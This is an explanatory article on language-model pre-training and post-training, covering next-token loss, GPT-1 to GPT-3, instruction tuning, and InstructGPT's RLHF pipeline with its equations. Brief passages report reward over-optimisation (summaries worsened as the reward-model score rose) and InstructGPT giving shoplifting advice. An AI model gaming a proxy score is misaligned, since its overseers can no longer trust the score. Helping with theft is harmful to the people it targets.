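# Pre-training and post-training of language models: what each supplies, and how demonstrations and human preferences divide the second stage

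## Up to 2021: what pre-training teaches, and why a base model does not yet do what it is asked

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the preceding text. Developers usually train one in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large and broad collection of web pages, books, code and reference works. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves and what it can reliably do. It uses far less data, which people choose carefully. In the classic form, the model first imitates written examples of good answers, then learns from human judgements about which of two answers is better.

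Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes, but a common view is that nearly all of a model's ability comes from pre-training. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many other methods mostly harness the results of training a predictor on a very large body of data. The experiments that first made this view plausible date from 2018 to 2021.

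### Predicting the next token

The network works on tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word breaks into several. OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That vocabulary is built up from the 256 possible values of a byte, so any string of characters can be written as tokens.

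Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

To train the network, a program takes a stretch of real text and looks up, at each position, the probability that the network assigned to the token that really came next. It takes the negative natural logarithm of each of those numbers and averages them:

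L = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This average is the cross-entropy loss, L. The program then shifts the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers L and moves on to the next stretch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

On text that the model did not see in training, the same average is called log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. Suppose the three correct tokens in a short passage got probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, which average to about 0.77. The perplexity is therefore about 2.15, so the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity would be 0 for a perfect predictor and 10.8 for one that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary. Companies still track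 base models this way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) points out that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own held-out code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

The loss can also be read as a measure of compression. With base-2 logarithms, −log₂ p is the number of bits that an ideal code uses for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) tested this with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released a year earlier, on English news articles from 2026, which were unlikely to be in their training data. The 14-billion-parameter model used 0.60 bits per byte of text, compared with 2.47 for the standard compression program zstd. The advantage disappears for small files if the size of the model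 is included in the total, which matters for archiving but not for judging what the model has learned. The advantage is largest on text that follows rules shared with other texts. On *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a language largely of his own making, the same model used 1.87 bits per byte.

### Why prediction requires so much else

Those shared rules include grammar, facts, style and arithmetic. To reach a low loss, a network must predict a plural verb after "the keys to the cabinet" and a name near the end of a sentence about who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. It must also match the style of the document, whether a contract or a love letter, and use the numbers in a worked sum to predict the one after the equals sign. A network that has learned none of this can still predict that "the" is common, but its loss stays high.

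Radford and colleagues argued that doing a task means estimating the probability of an output given an input and a description of the task, and that all three can be written as one string of tokens. Web text contains many such strings. On one page in GPT-2's training data, a man remarks that the word "perfume" sounds better in French, as "parfum". Predicting "parfum" takes a little translation. A model trained only to translate would have the same objective for that word, while a language model's objective also covers the surrounding words. A language model that reached the lowest possible loss on the whole text would therefore also reach it on the translation.

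In preliminary experiments for GPT-2, sufficiently large models did learn tasks from plain prediction, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision. Translation from French is an example. The team had filtered non-English pages out of the training data, and a language detector later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 for French-to-English translation on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. That beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired texts, but was well below the best such system, which scored 33.5.

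Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, note that many websites consist only of trivia questions and their answers, which is exactly the data one would collect to train a question-answering system. They suspect that such material accounts for a large part of what base models can do. If so, "unsupervised" pre-training includes a good deal of ordinary instruction that nobody arranged. The case for pre-training as the source of ability would be just as strong, but the contents of the training data would matter as much as the objective.

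### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Before 2018, building a program for one language task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, generally required a large set of labelled examples of that task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a model to predict the next token in a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. The model, now called GPT-1, was a 12-layer Transformer, the network design behind most language models since. For each task, they then took a fresh copy of the trained model, added one output layer and continued training on that task's labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Three passes through the examples were usually enough.

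The fine-tuned copies of GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. Pre-training did not always make up for a shortage of labelled examples. On a dataset of sentence pairs with only 2,490 examples, GPT-1 scored 56.0%, while an older system trained on several tasks at once scored 61.7%. Every new task also still needed its own dataset and its own copy of the model.

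In 2019, OpenAI tried using GPT-2 for tasks without fine-tuning it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts that received some approval from other users. For each task, the researchers wrote a text whose natural continuation would be the answer. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. Leaving out this hint lowered the model's score by 6.4 points on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. Even with the hint, the summaries were poor, scoring barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-2 was right 4.1% of the time, and the smallest model in the series was right no more than 1% of the time. Radford and colleagues called the performance far from usable,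 but it improved steadily with model size.

GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from better-curated web pages, books and Wikipedia. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model its tasks only through the prompt, the text a user supplies for the model to continue, and did not change its parameters. A "zero-shot" prompt holds only a description of the task, a "one-shot" prompt adds one solved example, and a "few-shot" prompt adds as many as fit in the model's input, typically between 10 and 100.

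On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score beat those of contemporary models fine-tuned to answer from memory. The gain was larger on WebQuestions, a similar dataset, where the score rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with many. A few dozen solved questions do not contain the answers to the others, so most of those extra 27 points must reflect facts that were already in the parameters but that GPT-3 did not produce when given the question alone. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers was unlike what GPT-3 had met in training. They leave open whether a model that works from examples is learning a new task or recognising one it had already learned. The scores alone cannot settle this question, which is important for working out what each stage of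 training supplies.

### What a base model does with a plain question

When a base model is given the line "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" is only one of the likely continuations. The line might come from a quiz sheet, where the next line is probably another question, or it might open a geography lesson or a forum post whose first reply is a joke. The model spreads its probabilities over all these kinds of document, roughly according to how often each appears in the training text, and samples its output from them. A list of further questions would not answer the question, but it would be a good prediction, which is all the model was trained to make.

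The same problem appears in LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, and Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Removing such words with a crude filter raised the score to 63.2%. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that exactly one word should follow. Brown and colleagues supplied that information through examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. The score fell with one example perhaps because one is too few to establish a pattern. The smallest model in the series lost almost 20 points with the new format. Prompting can therefore specify a task, but it is unreliable and depends on a model large enough to pick up the specification.

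A base model also has no fixed speaker. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the preceding text. Better prediction does not solve this, because a larger model also better imitates the parts of the internet that nobody would want from an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, measured the toxicity of text from models of increasing size. Without any intervention, toxicity rose with size, after both harmless and toxic openings.

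### An assistant in the prompt

Askell and colleagues first tried a remedy that required no training. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which a person asks for help and an assistant answers politely and accurately. They placed this text before whatever the user typed. The conversations establish what kind of document this is and who is speaking, so the most probable continuation of the user's message is another helpful reply.

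The prompt improved scores on about 200 test items in which the model had to pick the better of two responses, and larger models benefited more. Scores also rose on items about avoiding harm, although the assistant never refuses anything in the prompt's 14 conversations. Presumably the model had already learned from its pre-training text that this sort of speaker avoids harm. On programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models perform worse but helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The human ratings are less informative about the prompt's effect, because they compared prompted models only with one another and with close variants. The team left unprompted models out of that test because they were unlikely to keep to a dialogue format or stop at the end of a turn.

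The 4,600-word prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could take in at a time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would save that space, but it would not have the same effect, because it changes which texts the model predicts in general, while a prompt supplies the earlier part of the text the model is continuing. For example, if a prompt consists of the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list becomes more likely to produce lists of numbers, but has no particular reason to begin with 64.

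Askell and colleagues therefore devised context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The method relies on the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, with each outcome weighted by its probability under P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. With P and Q swapped it is about 0.51, so the order matters. Pre-training also minimises a KL divergence, because the expected cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the true distribution of text to the model's distribution, plus a term for the unpredictability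 of the text that no model can reduce.

For context distillation, P comes from the original model p₀ with the prompt C in front, and Q from the copy in training, q, without it:

L = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ q(X) )

The passages X come from a large body of text, such as the pre-training data. At each step, the original model reads the prompt followed by the passage, while the copy reads only the passage. Training then adjusts the copy to bring its predictions closer to the original's. On many but not all of the tests, the trained copy did about as well as the prompted original. Human raters slightly preferred the original with the full prompt, choosing it about 53% of the time.

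Askell and colleagues expected prompts to be of limited use, because a prompt can only select among things the model already imitates. They wanted the system to be honest about its real abilities instead of convincingly imitating an honest person. Human assistants in the training text can book flights, so a model in the role of an assistant may well imply that it can too.

### Training on instructions

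Two groups took another route in 2021 and trained models to follow instructions, using labelled datasets that language researchers had spent years building for translation, sentiment, entailment and other tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each, to turn rows of data into plain English requests with answers. They fine-tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture and named the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and, to test the model on one cluster, fine-tuned it only on the others. The FLAN model tested on entailment had therefore not been fine-tuned on any entailment dataset.

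With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. Its 30,000 steps of fine-tuning covered about 250 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pre-training collection. So little practice on unrelated tasks seems more likely to have taught the model to carry out requests than to have taught it much about entailment.

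Two further results from Wei and colleagues support that reading. When they repeated the fine-tuning with the same inputs and outputs but without the instructions, the model did substantially worse on unseen tasks, so the gain did not come simply from practice with varied tasks. Instruction tuning also adds little when the task already resembles pre-training text. On seven datasets where the task amounts to finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN improved on its base model in only three.

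The effect of instruction tuning again depended on model size. It helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but harmed those of 8 billion and below. The FLAN team suggested that learning about 40 tasks uses up a small model's whole capacity, but did not test this. Sanh and colleagues' T0 had only 11 billion parameters, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task that it had not trained on. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, since FLAN's series has no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters. T0 also had a different network design and more varied prompt wordings, written by 36 contributors whom the team had encouraged to be inventive. More wordings per dataset raised T0's typical score and reduced its sensitivity to the phrasing of a request, which had been one of the main problems with prompting GPT-3.

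Both groups used exercises with known answers, most of them short. Much of what people ask of an assistant, such as advice or a letter to a landlord, has no known correct answer that an academic dataset could supply. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was about the same size as FLAN, took its training signal from people instead.

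## 2019 to 2022: demonstrations first, then comparisons

InstructGPT's method came from earlier OpenAI work on narrower tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People struggled to score outputs consistently with numbers, so hired labellers instead picked the best of four outputs for the same prompt. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives an output a score meant to match the labellers' judgement. The language model then wrote new outputs, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring outputs more likely. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

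The method needed very little data to change a model's style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's cheerful story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its vivid descriptions 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly learned to copy sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries, 97% and 89% of the time. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than what the researchers meant by quality, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

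Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much more effort into working with the labellers. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches, which made bad data easier to catch. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers also used larger models, which they first trained to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

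Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons over the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the Reddit summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gain, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version was still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length. A model can therefore write better summaries than the examples it started from. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the comparisons, because Reddit users are not careful summarisers and the team could not afford an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations to test against.

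In the same experiments, Stiennon and colleagues trained models more and more strongly to get a high score from the reward model. Labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the score kept rising. A reward model is trained on only certain kinds of output, and its scores become unreliable on others.

### Forty labellers and three sets of prompts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and to nearly any request a customer might make. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They tested how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and how well candidates answered sensitive prompts. Of the 19 labellers who later filled in a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi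 and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Labellers wrote the first prompts, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom gave it instructions. By the labellers' count, 57% of the customers' requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which dominate academic datasets.

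| Used for | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Imitating the demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt x paired with a written example of a good answer y. Training on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the answer has T tokens, the loss in its usual form is:

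L_SFT = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training on demonstrations uses the pre-training loss, but computes it only on the tokens of the answer. The model still reads the prompt, so it learns to answer requests but not to write them.

The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that labellers had written and 88 for customers' prompts. They came to roughly 600,000 tokens, compared with the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's pre-training. The model went through the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting the exact wording of demonstrations it had not seen, but its answers kept improving according to both the reward model and human raters. This can happen because there are many ways to word a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose their final SFT models by reward-model score. Since the reward model was trained on comparisons, the comparisons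 influenced the selection of even the models trained only on demonstrations.

### Turning rankings into a score

The team collected comparisons by asking labellers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking takes less work than judging the pairs one at a time, but pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step solved the problem.

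The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable and using it in the next stage would have taken much more compute.

To get from rankings to numbers, the method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics for the outcome of paired contests. It says that the probability of a labeller preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is:

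P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

L_RM = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller prefers the other answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results, since only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

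The labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, which limits how well any single score can predict their choices. In a test that split the labellers into five groups and left one out of training, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. So the models learned preferences that carried over to other labellers, though all five groups had passed the same screening.

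### Training against the score

In the last stage, the program draws a customer's prompt, the model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model's parameters. It uses another network to estimate the expected score. If the answer scored above the estimate, PPO makes its tokens more likely, and if it scored below, less likely. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. InstructGPT generated 256,000 answers in this stage, about eight for each prompt.

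The full objective has two additions to the score:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ ln π(z) ]

The first average, E, is over customers' prompts and the model's answers to them. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm in the first bracket, averaged over the model's answers, is the KL divergence from the model to its reference, so β sets the size of a KL penalty. In the last term, z is a passage of pre-training text, and γ sets the weight on predicting such passages well. OpenAI used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

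The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. Context distillation averaged over the predictions of the original model, whereas this penalty averages over the answers of the new one. If the new model always gives an answer that the reference model gives nine times in ten, the divergence is only 0.11, even though the new model has dropped every alternative. If it always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8. The penalty is therefore fairly small for lost variety but large for answers the reference model is very unlikely to give, which suits its main purpose of keeping answers close to those the reward model can score reliably.

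On human ratings, the best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 did badly. Something has to limit how far the model moves from its reference, but these results do not prove that it must be an explicit penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), such penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

### Where the penalised objective leads

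Leaving out the pre-training term, the best possible model for this objective has an exact formula, which Ziegler and colleagues were already using in 2019:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

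The proof is short; *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent version. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β · ln(π*/π_ref) + β · ln Z. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from this same rearrangement.) Putting this expression for r into the objective gives:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

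The term β · ln Z does not depend on the model being trained, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*. The objective is therefore highest at π*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The rarer answer has a reward of 1 and the common one a reward of 0, with β = 0.5. The factor for the rarer answer is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which raises its 0.1 to 0.739, while the common answer stays at 0.9. Dividing both by their sum of 1.639 gives about 0.55 for the common answer and 0.45 for the rarer one. The best model therefore still gives the common answer slightly more often, although the reward model scores the rarer one higher. Always giving the rarer answer would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The 0.55/0.45 split scores 0.25, and leaving the reference unchanged scores 0.10.

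Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence. They point out that without the KL penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. For example, the best writing assistant would produce the same poem every time.

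Under the same formula, an answer that the reference model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward advantage is much larger. If the answer's reference probability in the example were one in a million instead of one in ten, the same advantage would raise it to about seven in a million, and it would need an advantage of 6.9 to reach even odds. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. On this account, reinforcement learning reweights what the reference model already does, so the result depends heavily on that model.

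With the value of β that OpenAI used, however, the optimum can be far from the starting model. At β = 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. That would make a one-in-a-billion kind of answer nearly certain, even if only 73% of labellers preferred it. (For long answers, the comparison is between kinds of answer, such as refusals, because any exact wording is very improbable.) InstructGPT cannot have come close to this optimum, because PPO learns only from answers that the model writes during training, and a one-in-a-billion kind of answer is unlikely to appear even once in 256,000 attempts. Ziegler and colleagues had measured a clear gap between their trained models and the optimum after 2 million attempts on a much simpler task.

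The more serious obstacle for a rare answer, then, is that the reward model never scores it. This is a good reason to start with demonstrations, which make the sort of answer that labellers want common enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT's answer over GPT-3's 85% of the time. Some of that advantage comes from GPT-3 not responding to an instruction by carrying it out, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt.

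Among the 175-billion-parameter models, each step improved the results. Plain GPT-3 did worst, then GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, then the SFT model, and InstructGPT did best. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which started from a different SFT model that had gone through the demonstrations only twice, with some pre-training text mixed in. InstructGPT's training also used more than twice as many labelled prompts. Still, a 73% win rate is a large gain over a model that already follows instructions, and the gain also appeared among labellers who had produced none of the training data.

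Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the instruction datasets behind FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models did no better than GPT-3 with a good prompt and slightly worse than the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 demonstrations. A small set of demonstrations that resembled customers' requests was more useful than a much larger set of academic tasks.

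InstructGPT also followed some kinds of requests that the labellers had barely covered. Around 96% of its training data was in English. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as a base model might when continuing a worksheet. InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the same prompt in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote a story mostly in English. The researchers picked these prompts as illustrations and did not measure the ability systematically. But with so little of the data in other languages, GPT-3 could probably already write French, and the training taught it to carry out a request instead of continuing the text.

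The truthfulness results depend on the measure. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, as in summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. By automatic scoring, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 69% for InstructGPT, all at the largest size. Human raters found a much smaller improvement, and two of the test's creators pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated it, as the paper acknowledges. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

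InstructGPT was about a quarter less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it had no advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

Customers did not necessarily get a model trained with the full method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the company's text-davinci-002 model was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had given the top rating. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO. Observations about "RLHF models" from that period may therefore describe models that were never trained with reinforcement learning.

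### The alignment tax and its repair

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other things. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", a cost in ability for getting a model to behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use the unaligned model instead. These are their results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with γ = 0 in the column headed "PPO only":

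| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO only | PPO with pre-training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

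The last term of the objective, which keeps the model predicting pre-training text during PPO, restored the few-shot scores to GPT-3's level or close to it, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a β of 2, a hundred times the usual value, failed to restore the scores and sharply reduced the reward. One plausible reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't require.

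The two rows for DROP suggest that lost ability doesn't account for all of the tax. With no examples, the repaired model scored 15.2, little better than before the repair. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 33.3, close to GPT-3. DROP scores an answer by how many words it shares with the correct one, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Examples show the model the expected format. The drop in few-shot translation under PPO alone is harder to explain this way, because those prompts already included examples that made the format clear.

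### What it cost

Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9, or about 0.13% of that. The reinforcement learning stage took 60, about 1.6%. Mixing pre-training text into this stage roughly doubled its training time, so perhaps half of the 60 went toward preserving what GPT-3 could already do.

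Adding less than 2% to the training computation, then, helped OpenAI's customers more than making the model a hundred times larger. These figures leave out the labellers' work, which was a large part of the effort. The small amount of added computation also fits the view that post-training mainly brings out existing abilities, since it leaves limited room to teach new ones. This evidence is indirect, because the amount of computation used to train a skill does not show how much of that skill the model already had.

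### Whose preferences these are

Ouyang and colleagues say that they did not align the model with "human values" in general. The labellers' choices reflected their own views and the instructions they had from OpenAI's researchers, who settled the difficult cases. The prompts reflected the interests of OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money, so the data seldom shows where people would have disagreed. Even with more labels, a single score per answer could not satisfy two groups who want opposite things.

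OpenAI also changed its instructions to labellers. For the training data, it asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT accordingly gave advice when asked how to shoplift without getting caught, whereas GPT-3 had only continued with a list of similar questions. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

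Some of InstructGPT's odder habits probably have the same origin. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The team had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspects that the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores in general.

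## 2022 to 2026: what demonstrations can teach and what comparisons add

InstructGPT improved when OpenAI added comparisons to its demonstrations, but this also increased the total amount of labelled data. OpenAI could in principle have paid for more demonstrations instead, though several reasons suggest that this would not have worked as well. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, partly because many of the experiments compare imitation with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, not human comparisons.

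### Judging is often easier than writing

Someone who cannot write a good sonnet may still be able to tell which of two sonnets is better. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that ranking outputs may be easier and faster than writing demonstrations when tasks get complex. Comparisons let people supervise work they could not do themselves, as long as they can still judge it.

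A similar gap may exist for the model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why RLHF usually does better in practice than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Neither of these adds information about what people want, and the paper proves that RLHF and DPO lead to the same best model under idealised conditions.

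To find out why, they used DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, keeping the settings and starting model the same. One version learned directly from human comparisons. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whatever fraction of the human data they used.

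Their explanation is the generation–verification gap, the idea that a rule for recognising a good answer can be simpler than a rule for producing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning can then search for outputs that satisfy it. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the summariser's size.

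If this is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. For two-word summaries, the longer route gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing when the score counted the words shared with one reference summary, because a model that knew the reference well enough to judge by it could write it out. These results make the explanation plausible for summaries. However, both routes learned from comparisons, so the experiment shows more about how best to use comparisons than about what they add to demonstrations.

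### Better than the examples, and worse

The SFT loss is lowest when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the labellers'. If a third of the demonstrations contain a mistake, a model that imitates them perfectly will make mistakes in about a third of its answers. It can do somewhat better by always giving its most probable answer, since mistakes that differ from one labeller to the next partly cancel out. But the loss does not favour the best demonstrations over the average ones.

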